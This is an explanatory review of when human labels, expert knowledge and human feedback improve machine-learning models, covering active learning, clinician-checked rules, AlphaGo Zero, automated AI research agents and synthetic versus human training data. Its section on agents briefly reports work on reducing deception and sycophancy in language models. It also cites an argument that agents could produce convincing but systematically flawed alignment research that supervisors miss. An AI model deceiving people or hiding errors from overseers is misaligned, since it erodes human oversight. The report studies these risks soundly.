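Rare classes cause a different problem. Suppose the tumours occupy a band of five consecutive scans somewhere in the order. Halving can't begin until somebody finds a tumour, which takes about 167 random labels on average. After that, fewer than 20 more labels are enough to find both edges of the band.

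At the start of most projects, the model's uncertainty is also a poor guide to which examples would help, because a model trained on a handful of labels gives unreliable probabilities. Researchers call this the cold-start problem, and *LAUD* (2025) tries to solve it by having a language model supply the first labels.

### Measured savings

*Improved detection of discarded fish species through BoxAL active learning* (2024) found that letting the model choose images substantially reduced the number people needed to label. The study trained a model to detect fish in images and scored it by mean average precision, which is higher when the model finds more of the fish with fewer false alarms. After ten rounds of training, the model trained on 1,100 random images scored 34.8 out of 100. The model trained on images it was uncertain about scored 34.4 by the sixth round, with 700 images, and 39.0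 with 1,100.

The two approaches performed equally well in the first three rounds, as expected from a cold start. Neither came close to the 47.3 that the model reached with all 3,005 images.

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, recommends expressing such savings as the number of labels the active method needs divided by the number random selection needs. For the fish, that ratio is about 0.64. The review cites one diversity-based method with a ratio of exactly 1.0, which means it saved no labels.

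Active selection also did well in *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025), where most of the benefit came within 30 labels. However, the goal there was to find one good solution to a software-engineering problem among thousands of candidates, rather than to train a model to classify every case accurately.

### When random selection did just as well

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, compared active and random selection on four collections of short texts, using three types of model. Active selection beat random selection in only 60.9% of comparisons. For most combinations of model and data, at least one active method did better than random selection, but the method that did so varied, and a developer has to choose one before seeing the results.

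Active selection did worse when one type of model chose the examples and a different type learned from them. It then beat random selection in only 37.5% of comparisons. In one extreme case, a neural network was 74.1% accurate when trained on randomly chosen customer reviews, but only 65.2% accurate when trained on reviews chosen by a committee of networks of another type. This matters in practice because labelled data usually stay in use longer than the model that selected them.

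Active learning helped more reliably when the task was finding names of people, places and organisations in text. When the same model chose the examples and learned from them, uncertainty sampling raised F1 by 0.3 to 1.7 points out of 100.

In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020), Munjal, Hayat and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers for each selection method on CIFAR-10 and on a similar collection with 100 classes. No method was significantly better than random selection. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 percentage points, so a lucky run could easily be mistaken for a real gain.

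In one test by Munjal and colleagues, a small change in training removed the apparent advantage of letting the model choose. A network trained on images chosen by the model reached 75.7% accuracy, against 74.1% for random images. When they switched to a different standard procedure for adjusting the network's weights, random selection was slightly ahead, at 80.1% against 79.6%.

Better training also saved more labels than any selection method. Munjal and colleagues used techniques that stop a network from memorising its training examples, such as randomly distorting the images. With random selection and 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network trained this way reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for an ordinary network with twice as many labels. A study that compares active learning with a poorly trained random baseline can therefore report a gain that a competent developer would not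 get. On ImageNet, the two active methods they tested usually did slightly better than random selection, but they could run each only once.

Later tests also gave mixed results. In *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) found that the best method differed between images, text and tabular data. On the same dataset, even a well-established method could do significantly better or worse than random selection, depending on the random numbers used to start the run. The 2023 study *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* is more favourable to letting the model choose, but only for tabular data.

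Developers can't easily find out which result applies to them. Lowell and colleagues point out that checking whether active learning works requires a large random sample for comparison, and labelling that sample uses up the money active learning was supposed to save. Developers need to label some randomly selected examples anyway, because the ones the model chooses include too many difficult cases to serve as a fair test set.

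### Separating the human label from the selection rule

Most of these results are not evidence about whether human labels are better than machine labels. Lowell and colleagues, for example, simulated the annotator by revealing labels that the datasets already contained. The models trained on actively chosen and randomly chosen examples learned from labels of the same quality, so any difference between them came from how the examples were chosen.

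To separate the two causes, an experiment has to vary both who labels the examples and how they are selected. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, using German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. They trained four small language models to detect hostility towards immigrants, as distinct from criticism of immigration policy. The labels came from online workers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or the open model Qwen3.5.

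The table shows the average F1 of the four classifiers after training on 530 labels. The active method is entropy-based uncertainty sampling, which did best of the four active methods that Hakimi and colleagues tried.

| Source of labels | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.704 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.668 | 0.673 |

With human labels, active selection helped all four classifiers, though one only slightly. With GPT-5.2's labels, it helped two, made no difference to the third and lowered the fourth's score by 2.6 points. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that no selection method reliably beat random selection. When examples were selected at random, GPT-5.2's labels were slightly more useful than the human workers' labels, and Qwen3.5's were less useful.

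The number of labels mattered more than the selection rule. Average F1 rose to 0.732 with 3,800 human labels and to 0.750 with 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, although one of the four classifiers did better with the 3,800 human labels. The GPT-5.2 labels cost $28, plus about $6 to filter the comments by topic. The human labels cost $316 for all 3,800, or $44 for the 530 used in active learning. On this task, labelling everything by machine was cheaper and usually more accurate than having people label selected examples.

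The experiment probably understates how much active learning can help, because a language model had already narrowed about 278,000 comments to 26,000 that mentioned immigration. Active learning might do well at finding the relevant tenth of a collection. The study also covers only one subjective task in one language.

People were still essential to the result. Workers labelled the 1,200 test comments, and an independent expert who relabelled 120 of them agreed with the workers' majority on 88%. In an early trial, human annotators agreed poorly when asked a single broad question, so Hakimi and colleagues split it into two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and, if so, whether it portrayed them negatively. The two questions also improved GPT-5.2's labels, raising the classifiers' F1 by 1.8 to 5.0 points at 3,800 labels.

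Selecting examples can still save money when the language model is expensive to run. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) uses active learning to reduce the cost of using a language model to judge which search results are relevant.

### Sending only the doubtful items to people

In many projects, a language model now labels everything and people relabel the items with the lowest confidence scores. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way of dividing the work and cites an earlier study that reported cost reductions of 50 to 96%. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes other schemes, in which a separate model checks the labels. Still others send people the items on which independent models disagree.

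It is hard to decide how uncertain an item must be before a person labels it. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets two cut-offs on an uncertainty score. A fast model labels the items below the lower cut-off, a slower reasoning model labels those between the two, and people label the rest. To set the cut-offs, the method tries many pairs on a sample with known answers and estimates each pair's error rate, adding a safety margin for sampling error. It then picks the cheapest pair whose estimate with the margin is below a chosen limit.

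With the error limit set at 5%, average error stayed between 3.3% and 4.5% on five sets of questions in maths, logic, coding and general knowledge. The method cost 46 to 86% less than using human labels alone. An older method, which lacked this one's safety margin, exceeded the limit.

No people took part, so those savings depend on Zeng and colleagues' assumption that a human label costs as much as the longest answer the models could generate. They also counted every human label as correct. If models label 70% of items with a 5% error rate and people label the other 30% without mistakes, the overall error rate is 3.5%. If people mislabel 10% of their items, which is plausible because they get the hardest ones, the overall rate is 6.5%, which exceeds the limit.

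A person can also help by correcting the rules that produce the labels. In *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users wrote simple labelling rules and then reviewed the 10% of texts on which a model was least certain or the rules disagreed most. Eighteen people tested three versions of the system, and those who had active learning produced more accurate labels than those who had only the rules. But the version without active learning also lacked a visual map of the data, so the map may explain some of the difference.

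If people review only the answers a model is least confident about, they miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Hakimi and colleagues found that such errors were more common in classifiers trained on machine labels. Among classifiers trained on human labels, 2 to 14% of mistakes were made with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11 to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21 to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. Checking a random sample of the confident answers would show how common these errors are, but if 2% of those answers are wrong, a reviewer has to read about 50 to find each mistake.

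## Does building human expertise into a model make it more accurate?

Expert knowledge makes a model more accurate mainly when the training data are scarce or misleading. When the data are plentiful and resemble the cases the model will work on, experts' corrections add little and can lower accuracy. In tasks where a program can practise on its own and score every attempt automatically, systems built without human knowledge have outperformed those built with it.

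Besides choosing features and writing rules, experts can give the model a prior, which is an expectation about the answer set before any data is used. They can also decide which experiments to run and mark parts of the input that the model should ignore.

The oldest way to build expertise into a model was to have specialists write if-then rules by hand, as in the expert systems of the 1980s. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) reports that these systems were usually incomplete and performed poorly because most tasks needed a very large number of rules. Newer methods let the model learn from data and use experts to correct what it learns.

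### Telling a model what to ignore

A model can learn a pattern that is real in the training data but dangerous to rely on. Gennatas and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients died less often because doctors treated them faster and more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

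Better labels wouldn't fix this, because the labels were already correct. An expert can instead tell the model which inputs not to rely on. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for relying on the wrong inputs:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (A × g)²

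Here g measures how much the model's output changes when one input, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes slightly. A is 1 for inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant and 0 for all others, so only the marked inputs add to the penalty. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and in most of the experiments it was 1,000. At that setting, a sensitivity of 0.1 to one marked pixel adds 10 to the loss, while a sensitivity of 0.01 adds only 0.1. (The full formula also includes a standard penalty that keeps the network's weights small.)

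To test the method, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of every image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, so a network could learn to read the square instead of the digit. In the test images, the shade was random.

A network trained on the ordinary digits got 96% of test images right. The same type of network trained on the images with squares got 99.6% of its training images right, but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and trained the network again, its test accuracy rose to about 96%.

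The correction recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, but the conditions were ideal. The researchers knew where the false cue was because they had put it there, and they marked it in every training image. Fewer marks were enough in a simpler test with small coloured images, where marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training set, changed which pattern the network learned. Marking 50 was enough if every training batch included some marked images.

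Marks can also reduce accuracy. In the coloured images, either of two patterns gave the right answer. Marking as irrelevant everything except the pattern that the network found more easily cut the number of examples it needed for 95% accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100. But marking that pattern itself as irrelevant made the network less accurate when it had few examples.

An expert may not have to mark anything. Ross and colleagues also trained a series of networks, penalising each one for relying on the inputs that earlier ones had used most. On the digits with squares, the second network already matched the accuracy of one trained on ordinary digits. The expert would then choose between finished models, which still requires knowledge from outside the data. If the test images had contained the same misleading squares as the training images, the first network would probably have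 scored highest.

### Asking clinicians to check what a model has learned

Gennatas and colleagues tested a similar idea on hospital records with no planted false cue. They used 24,508 intensive-care cases recorded at one hospital between 2001 and 2008 to predict which patients would die there. An algorithm produced 126 rules, each identifying a group of patients by a few measurements, such as age, heart rate and blood oxygen.

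Fifteen clinicians then judged whether each group was at higher or lower risk than patients in general, without seeing the actual death rates. This took about 41 minutes each, or roughly ten hours in total. The researchers ranked the rules twice, once by the clinicians' estimates and once by the actual death rates, and removed those whose two rankings differed most.

| Test data | Effect of removing the most disputed rules |
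|---|---|
| Patients from the same records as the training data | Less accurate |
| The same patients, after the database's managers recoded some measurements | More accurate |
| New patients from 2008 to 2012 | More accurate |

The clinicians' knowledge improved performance and reduced the amount of training data needed, but only when the data changed. On the changed records, models that used only the rules clinicians broadly agreed with reached their best performance with about 400 patients, while models that used all the rules needed about 800. The first set of models still did significantly better when both were trained on 6,400 patients, so the clinicians' knowledge was not just making up for a shortage of data. The advantage disappeared when the training and test patients both came from the newer records.

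Some of the disputed rules reflected problems in the records. For example, the Glasgow Coma Scale measures how responsive a patient is. Staff can't assess this properly in a patient with a breathing tube, and the database gave these patients the lowest possible score. About 19% of them died, compared with 28% of low-scoring patients who had no tube. Mixing the two groups made a low score look less dangerous than it is, and the clinicians, who knew what a low score normally means, rated the risk higher than it appeared in the data.

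A measure of blood oxygen had a different fault. It was missing for 54% of patients, and the training data contained the average value instead. Nearly all of those patients had no breathing tube, so a value close to the average meant that a patient probably wasn't on a ventilator. The data didn't record who had a tube, and the model learned this difference between patients as if it were a difference in blood oxygen.

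The clinicians also made mistakes. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients in otherwise fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high levels of urea nitrogen and bilirubin in the blood. Removing every disputed rule therefore discards some real knowledge along with the coding faults. When the researchers kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, accuracy fell even on the changed records.

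Developers have to decide how much weight a model should give to clinicians' judgements, and the usual way of tuning it can mislead them. If they have enough data and compare settings on held-back patients from the same records, the setting that ignores the clinicians' judgements will appear best. To see the benefit of those judgements, they need to test the model on patients from another time or place. All of the data in this study came from one hospital, so it is unclear how much the clinicians' judgements would help a model used at another hospital.

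### The argument against building knowledge in

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into AI systems usually turns out to be wasted effort, because general methods that can use more computation eventually do better. He accepts that it always helps at first. Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, and if it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system.

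But computation keeps getting cheaper. Built-in human knowledge gives a system an initial advantage that then levels off, while a system that relies on learning, or on searching through many possibilities, can keep improving as computing power grows. Built-in knowledge can even slow progress, because it makes systems more complicated and harder to scale up, and takes time away from work on general methods.

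Sutton supports this with the history of several fields. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once designed programs to look for edges and other features they had chosen, but neural networks now learn better features from the images. Sutton argues that the world is too complex for people to write down, so developers should build systems that can discover things for themselves instead of building in what people already know.

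Sutton's argument is an interpretation of history, and he chose cases in which the general method had already won. The image networks he praises also build in some human knowledge. They use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture, on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

The intensive-care study suggests a more important limit to Sutton's approach. Its models had more patient records than they could use, but clinicians' judgements still helped because every extra record had the same coding faults. Sutton's approach would be to collect records from many hospitals with different coding practices, so that the false patterns no longer predicted who died. That might well work better than asking clinicians, but a hospital may not be able to get those records, and more computing power can't make up for not having them.

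### Learning Go without human games

The board game Go provides strong evidence for Sutton's view, because researchers trained the same kind of network with and without human examples. Human games are useful training material. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on professional games until it could predict the expert's move in 55% of positions, about as well as a strong human player. Without looking ahead, it beat a conventional Go program in 97% of games. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also learned from human games at first.

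Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with nothing but the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

1. A neural network looks at the board, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search explores how the game might continue after the most promising moves, which usually leads to a better choice than the network's own.
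3. The program plays whole games against itself, using the search to choose each move.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the results of the search, and its estimates closer to who actually won. The next round of searches then starts from a better network.

The program made random moves at first and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. The human-trained network played better at first and predicted professional moves more accurately, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

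After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. Master had the same algorithm and type of network but also used human games and hand-designed features. Demis Hassabis and David Silver of DeepMind, quoted in Scientific American, wrote that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

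That fairly describes its knowledge of Go, but human expertise in network design still mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The 100–0 result therefore reflects a better design as well as the absence of human data, so the comparison between two networks of the same design is better evidence about the value of human games.

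### Matching experts and being right

A developer who judged the Go networks by how often they predicted a professional's move would have chosen the weaker player. One of the design changes also made the network slightly worse at predicting these moves but made the program much stronger.

This can happen because professionals don't always play the best move, and a network that copies them closely also copies their mistakes. The annotators who missed small tumours created the same problem. In Go, however, the rules determine who won, so researchers can compare two players without asking an expert. No such rules determine what a liver scan shows, and a program can't create millions of new patients to practise on. Self-play therefore shows that human examples can be unnecessary when a program can check its own results, as it can for some of the mathematics and coding problems developers use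 to train language models.

### When AI agents develop the model

AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks using software tools, can now do much of the work of developing a model. They propose training methods, write the code and run the experiments. How well they do this without expert guidance seems to depend on whether they have a clear score to improve.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in small language models. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in groups of five. Each agent read a survey of existing research, chose a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on several public tests. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. A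 method's main score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model's results and perfect results it closed. The researchers disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience of technical AI safety research contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

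Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had no chance to see how their ideas performed and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, whereas there were about four human ideas per problem. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes the result look better than it is. If the scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four about 1.0.

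On all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, so chance doesn't explain the whole result. But the improvement was over the untrained model, so it doesn't show that the agents' methods would also beat the human ideas on that test.

In another 30 runs, the researchers gave the agents a human idea to start from. These agents did about as well as those that chose their own direction, which suggests they didn't need an expert to tell them where to begin. They still relied on human expertise, because all of them had access to the same published research. In a single trial on one problem, leaving out the survey of that research reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. People had also chosen the tests, which mattered because methods that agents developed using only one test did not carry over well to others.

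*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task without a score. The team took the central questions from two unpublished AI papers and asked agents, again using Opus 4.8, to write a paper on each. One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents had six days and $3,000 to spend on using Opus 4.8, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

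The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Although the tasks were different, this was a large advance on the results from the earlier benchmark *EXP-Bench*, where leading agents completed only 0.5% of experiments taken from published AI papers.

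Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the research. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

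Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the choice of model doesn't explain why the agents succeeded in one and failed in the other. In the alignment study, the agents received a score after each attempt and could build on what had worked. In the open-ended study, they had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an approach. Expert judgement still seemed to make the most difference in decisions like these.

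Language models may also draw on a narrower range of ideas than human researchers. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models summaries of the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked them for new ideas. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate pieces of existing work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. The comparison is uneven because the human ideas had already been good enough to publish. A narrow range of ideas also isn't necessarily bad. In the alignment study, 98% of the agents' methods for making models less likely to give in to users relied on the same basic technique, and their scores still improved.

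A bigger risk is that nobody notices errors in automated research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks where people can't reliably judge the results, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that both they and their human supervisors miss. The two rejected papers don't test this argument, because their faults were obvious to reviewers who had spent months on the same questions.

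## Do language models still gain from human-written data and human feedback?

Language models still gain from human-written data and human feedback, but the gain depends on the task and is often too small to justify the cost. Where software can check an answer, a model can learn mostly from its own attempts. On some other tasks, text written by another model can replace most of the human examples at about a hundredth of the price. Human feedback makes people like a model's answers more, but it doesn't always make those answers more accurate.

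### How developers teach a language model to answer

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of which people wrote. After this stage, called pre-training, it can continue a document but often doesn't do what a user asks. Developers then apply some or all of these steps:

1. People, or another model, write good answers to a range of requests, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
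2. The model gives two or more answers to each request, and raters choose the better one. Their choices are the preference data.
3. Training on the preference data makes the model favour the kind of answer that raters chose.
4. For tasks such as mathematics, the model tries each problem several times, software checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Step 3 usually tries to minimise the following loss for each pair of answers:

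loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁ is the score of the answer the rater preferred and s₂ is the score of the other. The logistic function, σ, turns the difference s₁ − s₂ into a probability. If both answers have the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate network called a reward model learns to produce these scores. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, doesn't use a reward model. It scores an answer as β × log(p / p₀), where p is the probability that the model now gives that answer and p₀ is the probability before preference training. The constant β controls how much this training can change the model.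 Training reduces the loss by making preferred answers more likely, relative to rejected ones, than they were before.

The training loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so when a rater prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training pushes the model towards the wrong one.

### What human feedback did for InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, shows why preference and accuracy need to be measured separately. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The fine-tuning data covered about 13,000 requests, and the rankings covered about 33,000. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 requests without human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

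Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's instructions included some examples of good answers.

Other tests showed that accuracy also improved. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But RLHF lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some ordinary pre-training into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these losses.

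The 85% figure doesn't measure accuracy, because most of the requests had no single right answer. About 46% were requests to generate text, such as a story, and fewer than 3% were questions about a supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks. Raters preferred these models to a baseline, GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' example answers, less than 30% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to the same baseline 73% of the time. The public collections contained plenty of human work, but on tasks that differed from what OpenAI's customers wanted.

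### A fixed number of examples or a fixed budget

Language models can now write example answers and choose between them, so developers can train models on this synthetic data instead of data from people. Two studies comparing the two reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, held the number of training examples constant and gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones. Four of their eight datasets were about whether evidence supports a claim, and the other four were about answering questions on a text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the synthetic examples, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from them.

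On almost every dataset, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. In a closer test, where most of the training sets had 5,000 examples, sets that included 125 human examples reliably produced better models than sets with none. The pattern was the same when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic data.

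In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) held the budget constant instead. They estimated that a human preference judgement costs $1.30, and a synthetic one about 1 cent for helpful conversation and 2 cents for summaries. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human judgements or about 98,000 synthetic ones for conversation. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, then used direct preference optimisation. Another language model judged how often the trained model's answer was better than a reference answer.

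At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the results levelled off or got worse. For helpfulness, the best human data made little difference until the researchers spent $13,000 on 10,000 examples, when it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. One model's win rate fell from 41% to 20% with the first 230 human examples and recovered only after about 6,000.

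The two results are compatible because a human example can be worth many synthetic ones and still be poor value. Ashok and May estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the benefit of adding 200 human ones. Dividing their estimates by 200 gives an exchange rate:

| Dataset | Synthetic examples equal to one human example (mean) | Same, using the median |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 6 | 1 |
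| ROPES (questions on a text) | 87 | 30 |
| WANLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 88 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions on stories) | 1,410 | 185 |

At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, a human example costs about 127 times as much as a synthetic conversation. At that ratio, human data would be worth buying for FairyTaleQA but not for the other three datasets. Their prices for summaries give a ratio of 67, at which human data would also be worth buying for WANLI. These comparisons are only illustrative, because the prices and exchange rates come from different tasks. Ashok and May warn against taking the largest estimates literally, and suggest that human data may allow a level of performance that no amount of synthetic data can reach.

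The studies also use different kinds of human data. In Ashok and May's datasets, people produced the examples themselves. Banerjee and colleagues' best human source for helpfulness came from people comparing answers in the style of an AI assistant. Another of their human sources inferred preferences from scores on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Reddit scores partly reflect humour and how many people saw a comment, so they are a poor guide to helpfulness.

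The studies' findings on mixing human and synthetic data are harder to reconcile. Banerjee and colleagues tried mixtures costing $13,000, with 95 to 99% of the money spent on human data. On average, almost none of them beat the better of the two sources alone. For one model's summaries, the mixtures won 52 to 56% of comparisons, while synthetic data alone won 72%.

How each study scored its models may explain some of this. Ashok and May's test questions came from the same human-made datasets as their human examples, so those examples also taught the model what kind of answer would score well. That can't be the whole explanation, because human data still helped when they trained on some datasets and tested on another. Banerjee and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it may have given higher scores to text that resembles a language model's own. On 50 pairs of answers for each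 task, the judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but for summaries the two researchers agreed only 60% of the time.

Synthetic data also depend on earlier human work that isn't included in their price. Ashok and May gave GPT-3.5 human examples to imitate, so even their "100% synthetic" sets depended on a few human examples. Most of the datasets may also have been in GPT-3.5's training data. Banerjee and colleagues' figure of one cent per conversation covers only running the generator and the judge, which other organisations had already trained. Almost all of that cent went on the judge, which compared each pair of answers 32 times.

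### Demonstrations of whole tasks

Human examples can be worse for training than the same number of synthetic ones. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding a product, by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click or type. They collected 2,700 demonstrations from people and 2,700 from an AI agent, using the same task instructions. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model completed on three tests after training on each set.

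| Test | Human demonstrations | Synthetic demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShop | 19.8% | 24.4% |
| WebVoyager | 35.4% | 53.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 9.0% | 16.8% |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that people take detours as they explore unfamiliar websites, and that a model then copies these detours. The AI agent worked from a text description of each page's structure, so it could go more directly to the right button. A realistic demonstration of human behaviour can therefore be a poor way to teach a model to finish the task.

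In a larger comparison, a model trained on 106,000 synthetic demonstrations completed 67.8% of the WebVoyager tasks. Adding 28,000 human demonstrations raised that to 68.5%, but lowered the score on Online-Mind2Web from 22.0% to 21.4%. The two sets of demonstrations showed different ways of working, and the model seemed to have trouble learning both. For instance, people sometimes scrolled within one part of a page, but the model trained on both sets almost always scrolled the whole page.

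The WebVoyager comparison is somewhat biased towards the synthetic data, because the researchers used that test's automatic judge both to discard failed synthetic demonstrations and to score the trained models. The synthetic data also did better on Online-Mind2Web, which has a different judge, so this bias doesn't explain the whole difference. People also wrote some of the task instructions, and Google had trained the Gemini model behind the agent. The final 8-billion-parameter MolmoWeb model still did worse than that agent on all four tests the researchers used.

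### A model trained only on synthetic text

*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, describes small models trained from scratch entirely on text that other models generated. The text is mainly questions and answers, many with written-out reasoning, based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The models had no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning before answering users.

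To test the synthetic text, the researchers trained three models with the same design and about the same amount of computation. One learned from the synthetic text, one from English Wikipedia and one from educational web documents. The Wikipedia and web models couldn't answer multiple-choice questions in a usable form, so the researchers gave them extra training in conversation and answer formats. The synthetic-text model still scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open questions.

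The comparison with Wikipedia is the most informative, because volunteers had written the facts in both cases. Rewriting those facts as questions, answers and reasoning made them much more useful to a small model. But the models that did the rewriting had learned from a leading language model's output, and so indirectly from the human text and feedback behind it. Volunteers had also selected most of the articles as the encyclopaedia's most important. The data was "fully synthetic" in that models wrote the sentences, but people still supplied most of the knowledge in them.

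Because the source material was limited, the models did poorly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, though they did well on some tests of truthfulness and specialist knowledge. The three models in the comparison had only about 600 million parameters each. The largest model trained on the synthetic text had 13 billion and used about 1 billion at a time, so the results don't show that the same method would work for a leading model.

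### Learning from answers that software can check

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers needs no example solutions or human raters. In Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, mostly on mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Software checked the final result against a known answer, or ran the code against a set of tests. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using the required format.

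Training then compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and rewards differ only by correctness, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes answers correctly.

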